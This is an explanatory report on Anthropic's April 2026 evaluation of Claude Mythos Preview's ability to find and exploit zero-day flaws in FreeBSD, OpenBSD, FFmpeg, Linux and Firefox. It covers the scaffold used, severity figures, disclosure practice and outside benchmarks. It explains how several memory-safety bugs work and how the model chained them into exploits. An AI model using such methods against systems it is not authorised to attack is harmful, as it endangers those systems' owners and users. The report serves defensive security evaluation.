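# Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview and zero-day vulnerabilities

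## What did Anthropic report in April 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, published a long technical blog post about what the model could do in computer security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and had written working attacks on some of them with little or no human help. They wrote for security researchers and practitioners who wanted to know exactly how the team had tested the model. The post did not go through the outside review that a journal would require, and Anthropic sells the model.

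Anthropic announced the model the same day but did not put it on general sale. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work, under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Two longer documents have the same date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the model's general abilities and behaviour, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the risk that the model might act against its makers' intentions.

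### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something it should not. One flaw in the April report has a fairly complete public history, which shows what happens to a vulnerability between discovery and repair.

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs on many servers. Its component for sharing files over a network includes a routine, dating from 2008, that checks the signatures on incoming messages. The routine copied up to 400 bytes of each message into a 128-byte area of memory without checking that they would fit. A long enough message spilled into neighbouring memory, including the place where the computer stores which instruction to run next. This is a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it. Such flaws are common in operating systems and browsers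 because their developers mostly use C and C++, which leave this kind of check to the programmer.

Nobody reported the FreeBSD vulnerability to its developers for seventeen years. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. The standard automated way to look for zero-days is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it tends to miss errors that appear only under an unlikely combination of conditions. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview worked on FreeBSD more as a human reviewer would, going through hundreds of source files over several hours.

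An attacker needs an exploit to use a vulnerability. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw to achieve the attacker's aim. Many memory-safety flaws can only cause a crash, because modern systems have defences that make it hard to turn a stray write to memory into control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues report that in this case the model produced an exploit that gave full control of the server to someone with no account on it, without human help after the initial request. The team says it might at first have assumed that one of the usual defences would block the attack, and only attempting the exploit showed that the defence did not apply.

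Carlini then triaged the vulnerability himself, checking whether it was real and how severe it was. Anthropic's public file on the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, includes his message to the developers. He told them that he had used a language model, had reproduced the whole attack on a fresh machine, and was "like 99% sure" of it but uneasy, because such an obvious mistake seemed like something somebody would have caught long ago.

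He sent that message privately, on 19 March 2026. This is coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the developers of a flaw in private and publishes details only after a patch or a deadline. The private period gives developers time to write a fix before attackers learn of the problem, and the deadline gives them a reason to hurry. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* describes the best-known version, from Google's Project Zero team, which allowed 90 days for a fix and then 30 more for users to install it. Anthropic's rule in April was also 90 days, with a wait of 45 days after a patch before it published full technical details. (It has since decided to shorten both periods to 30 days for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains.)

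FreeBSD fixed the flaw within a week. The developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, wrote a fix on 24 March that adds the missing length check, and FreeBSD (2026) released it two days later with a public advisory. The advisory's impact paragraph mistakenly mentions an "authenticated user". According to FreeBSD's description of the problem, the attacker need not log in first, and markj wrote "unauthenticated" in the note on the fix. FreeBSD credits the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The fix and advisory are good independent evidence that the flaw was real and serious, but Anthropic's account is the only source for which Claude model found it and how much a person contributed.

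Affected FreeBSD servers remained vulnerable until their administrators updated and restarted them. A vulnerability that is public and patched but still present on systems that have not installed the patch is called an N-day. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because attackers can see from the patch where to look and the only remaining protection is the time it takes to write an exploit. Anthropic (2026) likewise cautions on its disclosure dashboard that its count of patched flaws does not mean that users have widely installed the patches.

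### The position a month earlier

In early March, the same team reported on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic did sell to the public. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, described a two-week search for flaws in the Firefox browser. They sent 112 reports to Mozilla, its developer. The reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it had fixed in 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives Mozilla's count of more than 100 bugs fixed, 22 of them security flaws. When Carlini and colleagues state in the April report that all 112 reports were true positives, they mean that each bug was real, not that each was a vulnerability.

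The March team then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws they had submitted to Mozilla and asked it to exploit them to read and write a file on a target machine, as an attacker would. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage that harmful code from a web page can do. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". They thought this favored defenders, who can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while attackers still have to build an exploit. They also warned that the gap was unlikely to last long.

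By Anthropic's figures, it lasted about a month. When the team repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, again without the sandbox, the model produced working exploits 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. The April news was mainly about exploits, because Opus 4.6 could already find serious vulnerabilities in a lot of important software. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start using models like Opus 4.6 at once.

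### The main claims

Carlini and colleagues' broadest claim is that Mythos Preview can find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits for them, "when directed by a user to do so". This describes what the model does on request and doesn't imply that it looked for targets on its own initiative. "Exploit" also covers a wide range of outcomes. On Linux, the exploits that worked all started from an ordinary user's access to the machine, and the team could not get the model to break in from outside. In the detailed part of the post, they refer to exploits for "most other major operating systems", which is slightly fewer than all of them, and they don't list the systems and browsers they count as major.

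Carlini and colleagues also say that they have identified thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the ones they describe, but that they cannot be certain of the severity. The model assigned the ratings, and the estimate assumes that the remaining findings would hold up as well as the 198 reports that human experts had checked. The figure is best read as a projection from an encouraging sample, because Carlini's team had not reviewed most of the findings individually.

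Anthropic also reports that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find flaws that would allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own instructions on somebody else's computer over a network. The next morning they had a complete, working exploit. This is an anecdote, and Anthropic does not say how many engineers tried, how often they failed or which software they targeted. The engineers were also presumably comfortable with code and with Claude, so the story is much better evidence that the task takes no security training than that it takes no skill.

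Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. It says the abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the training data. If the claim is right, any developer that builds a good enough general coding model should expect similar abilities, whether or not it wants a hacking tool.

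### What the authors held back

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no complete patch on 7 April, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of those. Part of the backlog arose because they had people validate the most severe findings before sending them to developers, to avoid overwhelming volunteers with doubtful reports. Most of the backlog was probably still awaiting validation. The researchers describe what they could discuss as a lower bound, and say that the exploits they were free to explain were the simplest ones. That may well be true, but readers could not verify it in April.

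In place of the missing details the post contains fifteen strings of letters and digits. Each one is a hash commitment, a published fingerprint of a secret document, which later proves that the document existed unchanged at that date. The fingerprint comes from SHA-3, a public mathematical function that turns a file of any length into a short string, here 224 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. Anthropic could therefore write up a flaw, run the write-up through SHA-3 and print the result without helping attackers. Once the company publishes the write-up, anyone can run the function again and compare the two strings. (The authors rest the scheme on the difficulty of working backwards. Strictly, what stops Anthropic from preparing two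 different documents and choosing between them later is that nobody knows how to construct two files with the same SHA-3 hash.)

A commitment proves almost nothing until Anthropic opens it. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the files behind the hashes "could be empty". Opening one shows that the company had that exact document on 7 April, so it could not have waited for somebody else's discovery and backdated its own. A working exploit in the document would let other people test the claim directly. But a hash doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw, or how many attempts it took. Fifteen documents also cannot establish thousands of findings, even if all of them are as described.

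The date of a commitment also needs outside confirmation. The April hash strings appeared on a public page, so anyone who saved a copy can confirm that they existed at that time. The dates in Anthropic's later ledger of commitments are weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges there that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. For example, Anthropic lists the commitment for the FreeBSD flaw under 20 March, but the hashed document contains a creation time of 14 May, so that hash cannot have existed in March.

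Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each string with a link to the document behind it once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw to the affected developer. This period is counted separately for each flaw, and the April report does not give the starting dates. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April itself, the deadline was 20 August 2026.

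## How did the model find and exploit the flaws?

For every zero-day they describe in detail, Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier bug hunts. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a place to work. Because the scaffold stayed the same, the improvement probably came mostly from the model.

### The search procedure

Carlini and colleagues set up a container, a sealed-off environment that held the target program and its source code and had no internet access. They ran Mythos Preview there through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model read files and run commands. They gave it a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

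Large projects have thousands of files, and many copies of a model given the same prompt tend to find the same bug. The team therefore asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that processes raw data from the internet or checks who is logging in might get a 5. The team then ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated files.

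An agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another, sometimes adding its own debugging code. At the end, it either reports that it found no bug or describes the bug it found, with an input that triggers it and steps to reproduce it.

The team then gave the report to another Mythos Preview agent and asked it to confirm that the bug was "real and interesting". This filtered out bugs that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody. The second agent probably shared some of the first's blind spots, since it was the same model, and the team still had people check the most severe findings.

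### Why the team looked for zero-days and memory errors

Most existing tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview. On Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, the model solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. A worse problem with tests that use known vulnerabilities is that the model may have read the answers during training. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws and, in a few cases, it referred to walkthroughs that others had published.

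A model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has described, but it may have seen similar flaws in other programs. Carlini and colleagues list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the strengths of language models. Finding undescribed flaws is still a valid test, since most human researchers also apply known patterns to new code.

The team focused on memory-safety flaws partly because they are common in operating systems and browsers, and partly because its members had long experience with them. People have also reviewed these programs so often that most of the easy bugs are gone, so finding the rest is a hard test. Most usefully, a tool can confirm memory errors. AddressSanitizer monitors a program's memory accesses as it runs and reports any that fall outside the permitted area. If it reports one, the bug is real, even if the model's explanation of it is confused. The report doesn't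 show how much an attacker could do with the bug.

Logic flaws, which are gaps between what code does and what its designers meant it to do, offer no such check. For example, a login function might let somebody in without a password while every memory access stays legal. To recognise the problem, a reviewer has to know what a login function is for. Carlini and colleagues report that the model is good at this, and that it found complete login bypasses in web applications and mistakes in cryptography libraries that could let an attacker forge certificates. They acknowledge that they could not validate these findings nearly as reliably as the memory errors, and in April they could publish almost no details, so the evidence for this part of the model's ability was much weaker.

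### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, used in many firewalls and routers. In 1998 its developers added selective acknowledgement, or SACK, to their implementation of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic relies on to arrive complete. Without SACK, a receiver can only report how much data has arrived before the first gap, so one lost packet makes the sender repeat all the later ones too. SACK lets the receiver also report which ranges have arrived after the gap.

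The sender keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes that it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the acknowledgement covers. It adds a new hole at the end if the acknowledgement reveals a gap further along.

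Mythos Preview found two mistakes in this code. The first was that OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was within the expected limits, but didn't check the start. This is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. The second was that OpenBSD added a new hole without checking that the list still contained one to attach it to. If a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also required a new one, OpenBSD would write to an invalid address and the machine would crash.

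An acknowledgement deletes the hole only if it starts at or before the hole's first byte, which is 11 in the example. It adds a new hole only if it starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is 20. Meeting both conditions looked impossible because no ordinary number is both at most 11 and greater than 20.

But TCP's numbers have only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again from zero. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which is like measuring the shorter way round a clock. This gives the right answer as long as the two are less than half the range apart, and genuine TCP numbers always are.

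Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 3 o'clock. An acknowledgement that starts at 8 o'clock is five hours after 3, so it counts as later than 3. The shorter way from 1 to 8 is five hours backwards, so it also counts as earlier than 1. Both conditions are now true, so OpenBSD deletes the only hole, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes. A check on the start of the range would have rejected this acknowledgement.

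Neither mistake has much effect on its own, which is probably why the flaw went unfixed for so long. A reviewer who noticed the missing check could reasonably have decided that it didn't matter.

The flaw, the most critical that Anthropic's team found in OpenBSD, let a remote attacker crash a machine repeatedly but gave no access to its data. OpenBSD (2026) wrote in its patch notice of 25 March that "TCP packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel". heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* reports that the developers fixed the bug with three lines of code and classed the patch as a reliability fix, and it questions whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic made it sound. I think the classification understates the problem a little, since a crash that anyone can repeat at will is serious for a firewall.

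Finding this flaw took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost under $50, but the team didn't know in advance which run would succeed, so it had to pay for the others too. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, most of them less serious. If that means around 40, the average was about $500 per finding, not counting the time of the people who checked them.

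### FFmpeg and FreeBSD

The FFmpeg flaw also came from a number that the code interpreted in two ways. The common H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and it marks empty entries with the number 65,535. The slice counter could go higher than that, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice had the same number as an empty entry. FFmpeg would then treat a block that did not exist as part of that slice, write outside the memory meant for the picture, and crash.

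Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so ordinary files never came close to the limit, and a fuzzer would be very unlikely to produce a frame with enough slices by chance. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit. The several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found several important vulnerabilities.

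The FreeBSD exploit is the best public example of the model finding an unknown flaw and using it to take over a system completely. The flaw was simple, as the code copied data without checking its length. For this target, the team added a sentence to the prompt asking for exploits, so that the team could report the most severe bugs first. The model then worked on its own.

Modern systems usually have two defences against this kind of error, and neither applied here. One is the stack canary, a secret value that the compiler places beside a routine's temporary storage. An overflow that reaches the stored address of the next instruction will normally overwrite the canary first, which makes the system stop. FreeBSD's developers used a setting that adds canaries only to routines with arrays of characters, and this routine had no canary because it stored its data in an array of integers. The other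 defence, which FreeBSD doesn't use, is to load the kernel, the central part of the operating system, at a random address so that an attacker has to guess where anything is.

FreeBSD explains in its advisory that the flaw affects kernels only when a particular security module is loaded, and Carlini called that module non-standard in the message that Anthropic later published. He and his colleagues were therefore too broad when they wrote that the flaw "allows anyone to gain root", or full control, "on a machine running NFS", the file-sharing service. The team also describes the exploit as relatively straightforward. An outside security company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so Mythos Preview's advantage here was that it needed no help.

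### Linux

In Linux, the model found many flaws that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory, and many of them could be triggered from another machine. After several thousand scans, it still had no working remote exploit because it could not get through all of Linux's layers of defence.

The model did better when it started as an ordinary user of the machine. A single flaw is rarely enough for such a user to take full control. Linux loads its kernel at a random address, so an attacker who can change one piece of memory doesn't know which address to change. A second flaw that reveals memory contents can supply that address. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to gain full control.

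They couldn't describe most of those in April, so they ran a trial on N-days instead. They gave the model 100 known memory-safety vulnerabilities in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those 40 produced an exploit that raised an ordinary user to full control. One of the harder ones took less than a day and cost under $2,000. (What this means for how fast people need to install patches is a question for later.)

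The trial doesn't rule out memorisation, because these flaws were public and the model had cited published walkthroughs for some Linux flaws. Carlini and colleagues reply that its exploits for unknown flaws were just as sophisticated. That is a reasonable argument, but readers could not compare the two sets of exploits in April. The two exploits the team published require a permission that most well-secured machines disable.

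### The comparisons with earlier models

The most quoted numbers come from tests on Firefox, where Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts. In the repeat experiment, described in the system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, or 250 attempts in total. The model worked with Firefox's JavaScript engine in a test program that imitated the part of the browser that handles a web page, again without the sandbox or other defences. As in March, it had to read and write a file, which JavaScript alone cannot do.

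The model succeeded in 181 attempts, or 72% of the total. In 29 more, it achieved register control, which means it could set values in the processor's own small working memory but did not manage to run its own code.

These were 181 successful attempts at exploiting a much smaller number of bugs. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) is wrong both to call them "181 usable attacks" and to say that Mythos Preview had found the vulnerabilities. Almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When the team removed those two bugs and ran the test again, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%, which would be 11 of 250 attempts, according to *Section 3*, a third party's transcription of the charts in the system card. The model still got at least partial control 85% of the time, compared with about 8% for Opus 4.6.

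Across both versions, Mythos Preview turned four different bugs into full exploits, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The headline ratio of 181 to 2 therefore mainly measures how reliably the model could identify the two best bugs and exploit them fully. That reliability matters to an attacker, who may need only one good bug, but the ratio is a poor guide to how many of Firefox's flaws the model could exploit.

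In the other comparison, which covers far more software, the models have to find the problems themselves. Carlini and colleagues took about a thousand repositories from OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters the code. They graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete control-flow hijack, which means taking control of what instructions the program runs next.

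Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 about 100 times. Each of them got to tier 3 once and no further. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten control-flow hijacks, all on separate and fully patched targets. (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* credits each of the older models with one tier 5 result, but their single best crashes were at tier 3.)

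Ten hijacks in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but these programs had already been through years of automated testing, each run was a single attempt, and the older models produced no hijacks. I find this comparison more informative than the browser one because it can't depend on two unusually exploitable bugs. However, Anthropic ran both tests itself and has not published the individual results.

### The limits of "autonomous"

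One of the failures involved a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' virtual machines apart on a shared cloud server. Its developers used a memory-safe language, which normally prevents out-of-bounds access. Such languages still let programmers turn off this protection for code that has to deal directly with hardware, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in that code. A malicious customer could use the flaw to write to the host machine's memory and easily crash it, but the model could not produce a working exploit that went further.

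Carlini and colleagues did not name the software because the flaw had no patch yet. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard now lists a similar flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, but does not identify it as the one from April.

People did more of the work on the browser attacks. For several browsers, the model found the flaws on its own and combined them into the core of an exploit. The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". One resulting exploit would let an attacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Another combined the browser exploit with two more, one to escape the sandbox and one to gain higher privileges, so the attacker could write to the operating system's kernel once the victim visited a web page.

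Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues list a browser exploit that escapes the sandbox among those the model wrote autonomously. They may mean a different exploit, but they don't say so, and the details were still secret. It is therefore unclear how much the researchers contributed to the most alarming browser attacks. They also chose the targets and built the scaffolds in every case, and they knew what a good exploit looks like.

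## Have outside tests and later results confirmed the claims?

### Thousands of severe flaws

In the week of the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities rested on just 198 reports that people had reviewed. The article is right about the basis for the claim. Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reports and came within one level of it in 98%. From these results, Carlini and colleagues projected over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

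The article is less reliable on other points. It states that Mythos Preview couldn't exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. That was true of attacks from another machine, but the model repeatedly took full control of Linux when starting from an ordinary user's account. The article also contrasts the ten hijacks from the OSS-Fuzz comparison with the claim of thousands, although the thousands came from a separate search.

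In May, Anthropic published a much better test of the estimate. It had by then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms (and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself) had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202, with these results:

| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
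| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

If the unassessed findings are confirmed at the same rate, the total will be 6,202 × 0.624, or about 3,870, which Anthropic reports as "nearly 3,900". Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of those, and the other 2,800 or so were projected. The projection would be too high if reviewers had assessed the most convincing reports first.

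The 89% and 62.4% figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 89% is how often reviewers chose the same severity level as the model, whatever the level. The 62.4% is the share of the model's high and critical findings that were real and still rated high or critical after review. False alarms lower this share, but moving a flaw from critical to high does not. Without the false alarms, the 62.4% would be 69%.

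Even so, definitions can't explain the whole gap. If all 198 reports in the April sample had been rated high or critical, exact agreement on 89% of them would mean that at least 89% kept such a rating. Carlini and colleagues don't give the mix of severities or say how they chose the 198. In a random sample of that size, chance would shift the figure by only four or five percentage points. The April sample was therefore probably not typical of later reports, perhaps because the team sent its most severe findings to reviewers first. The 98% figure was also less reassuring than it sounded, since a report downgraded from high to medium had moved only one level and would still count towards it.

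The claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities still holds, but by a considerably smaller margin than the April report implied. The claim of over a thousand critical vulnerabilities remains untested because the May update counts critical and high-severity vulnerabilities together.

Anthropic also reports results from the organisations in Project Glasswing. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the rate of false alarms better than human testers'. The reported total after a month was more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities. The update attributes this total to the partners alone in one passage and to Anthropic and the partners together in another, so it is unclear whether it includes the 6,202.

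According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found with Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148. Developers have little reason to fix false alarms, so a count of fixes is better evidence than a count of reports. The count doesn't show how many of the 271 vulnerabilities were severe, or how much more effort went into the second search than the first.

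### Finding flaws: better than other models?

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, accepted that the model was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous. But Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, said it was "just not true" that the model was better at this than other models, though he gave no evidence. He also thought there was "something fishy" about the data because developers had patched so few of the flaws. They had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, but this is stronger evidence that repairs take a long time than that the flaws aren't real.

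Some evidence does support Schneier's view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole project. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model always spots the flaw when it sees that function, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. A test that uses only the faulty function would give this model the same perfect score as a model that raises no false alarms. On the whole program, it would report the real flaw along with about 500 false alarms, and somebody would have to check every report.

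David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a stricter test at University College London. They took six flaws that public evidence links to Mythos Preview: the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, one in Linux and three in FFmpeg. They gave each model the file that contained the flaw, or two files for FreeBSD, but no hint of what was wrong. The models didn't have to search the whole project, but they still had to find the flaw within the file, which was 4,461 lines long in the OpenBSD case. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and the researchers judged by hand whether it had identified the right flaw.

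OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, three on FreeBSD and two on one of the FFmpeg flaws. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, never succeeded. The third model, which the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded once, also on FreeBSD, but its identifier in the paper is dated May 2025, so it was probably a much older version of Claude. No model found the OpenBSD, Linux or H.264 flaw from the April report. The models usually reported other suspicious-looking code in the same file instead.

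This seems to favour Anthropic, since the other models missed most of the flaws even when given the right file. But David and Gervais didn't test Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how it would have scored under the same rules. The models they tested were limited to read-only tools and 15 minutes per stage, whereas Mythos Preview could run the target program in Anthropic's tests. Three attempts is also very few. A model that finds a flaw in a third of its attempts will still miss it three times in a row about 30% of the time. Anthropic's team, by comparison, made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence does not separate the model's ability from the effects of the scaffold and the search budget.

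The scaffold can make a large difference. In *CODE-AUGUR*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that makes a model write down its assumptions whenever it judges code safe. A fuzzer then looks for an input that breaks one of those assumptions. They tested it on real projects into which the organisers of a US government competition had planted vulnerabilities. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap open-weight model, the system found 51 vulnerabilities, including both planted and new ones. Claude Code, running the more expensive Sonnet 4.6, found 44.

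Luo and colleagues also report that their system, again with DeepSeek, found a bug in the cryptography library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. Finding it took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. They don't say what they gave the system in that experiment, or whether they pointed it at the relevant part of the library. They also chose this single bug knowing that it was there. The result shows that a cheap model can sometimes find one of the same bugs as Mythos, but the $1.39 isn't comparable with the cost of Anthropic's open-ended search of OpenBSD.

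The closest thing to a direct comparison with earlier AI scanners comes from curl, a data-transfer library that many people had audited. Its maintainers had reportedly used several such scanners before they got access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and that the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. This is disappointing for a model with its reputation, but the last scanner used has the fewest flaws left to find, and curl may not have had many.

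Epoch AI also examined public vulnerability records from 21 notable organisations. The number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The jump coincides with the release of Mythos Preview and doesn't depend on Anthropic's own counting. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If companies had spent that much on searches with an older model, the numbers would probably have jumped too, but nobody has tested by how much.

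Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. It sees a clearer advantage in the model's fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, partly because the model can often check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. This seems a fair reading of the evidence.

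### Writing exploits

The evidence for a lead in exploitation is much stronger. Two academic benchmarks published after the April report test exploitation directly. Each gives a model a known flaw and requires it to produce a working attack.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. A program then checks which of 16 steps towards full control the model's exploit achieves. It repeats the checks for the higher steps with a different memory layout each time, so that an exploit can't succeed by relying on a fixed address. The last step is to run any code the attacker likes, outside the sandbox that V8 puts around a page's data. In a browser, this amounts to control of one tab.

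Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the last step for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that step in the same set-up, although one did so for two flaws with its developer's own scaffold. The count of 21 includes every flaw that Mythos Preview exploited at least once across two versions of the test, with three trials each.

ExploitGym, a broader benchmark from a group led by four universities and research institutes, has 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Models have two hours for each, with the usual security defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw, which the benchmark doesn't count as a success. The group told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the 898 flaws can give an attacker control, so Mythos Preview probably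 succeeded on about a quarter of the possible cases.

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, but outsiders designed the tests, and the ExploitBench team verified the results from the transcripts. Memorisation is a more serious worry because all these flaws were public, though there is good evidence against it in one case. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a 2023 flaw that worked almost every time, while the published exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark, said he had privately discussed the same plan with an earlier exploit's author and that they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

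Anthropic addressed the same worry with a test on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks that became public only after every tested model's training data ended. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed at all 12. It took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The benchmark is Anthropic's own, and it compares only Anthropic's models.

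Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although the ranges overlap, Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 clear, largely because of the newer and harder tests. Earlier comparisons had put the two models level. According to Epoch AI, this was because some of the older tests were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, and because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

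### Attacking a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test from April. In the first, the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

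The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

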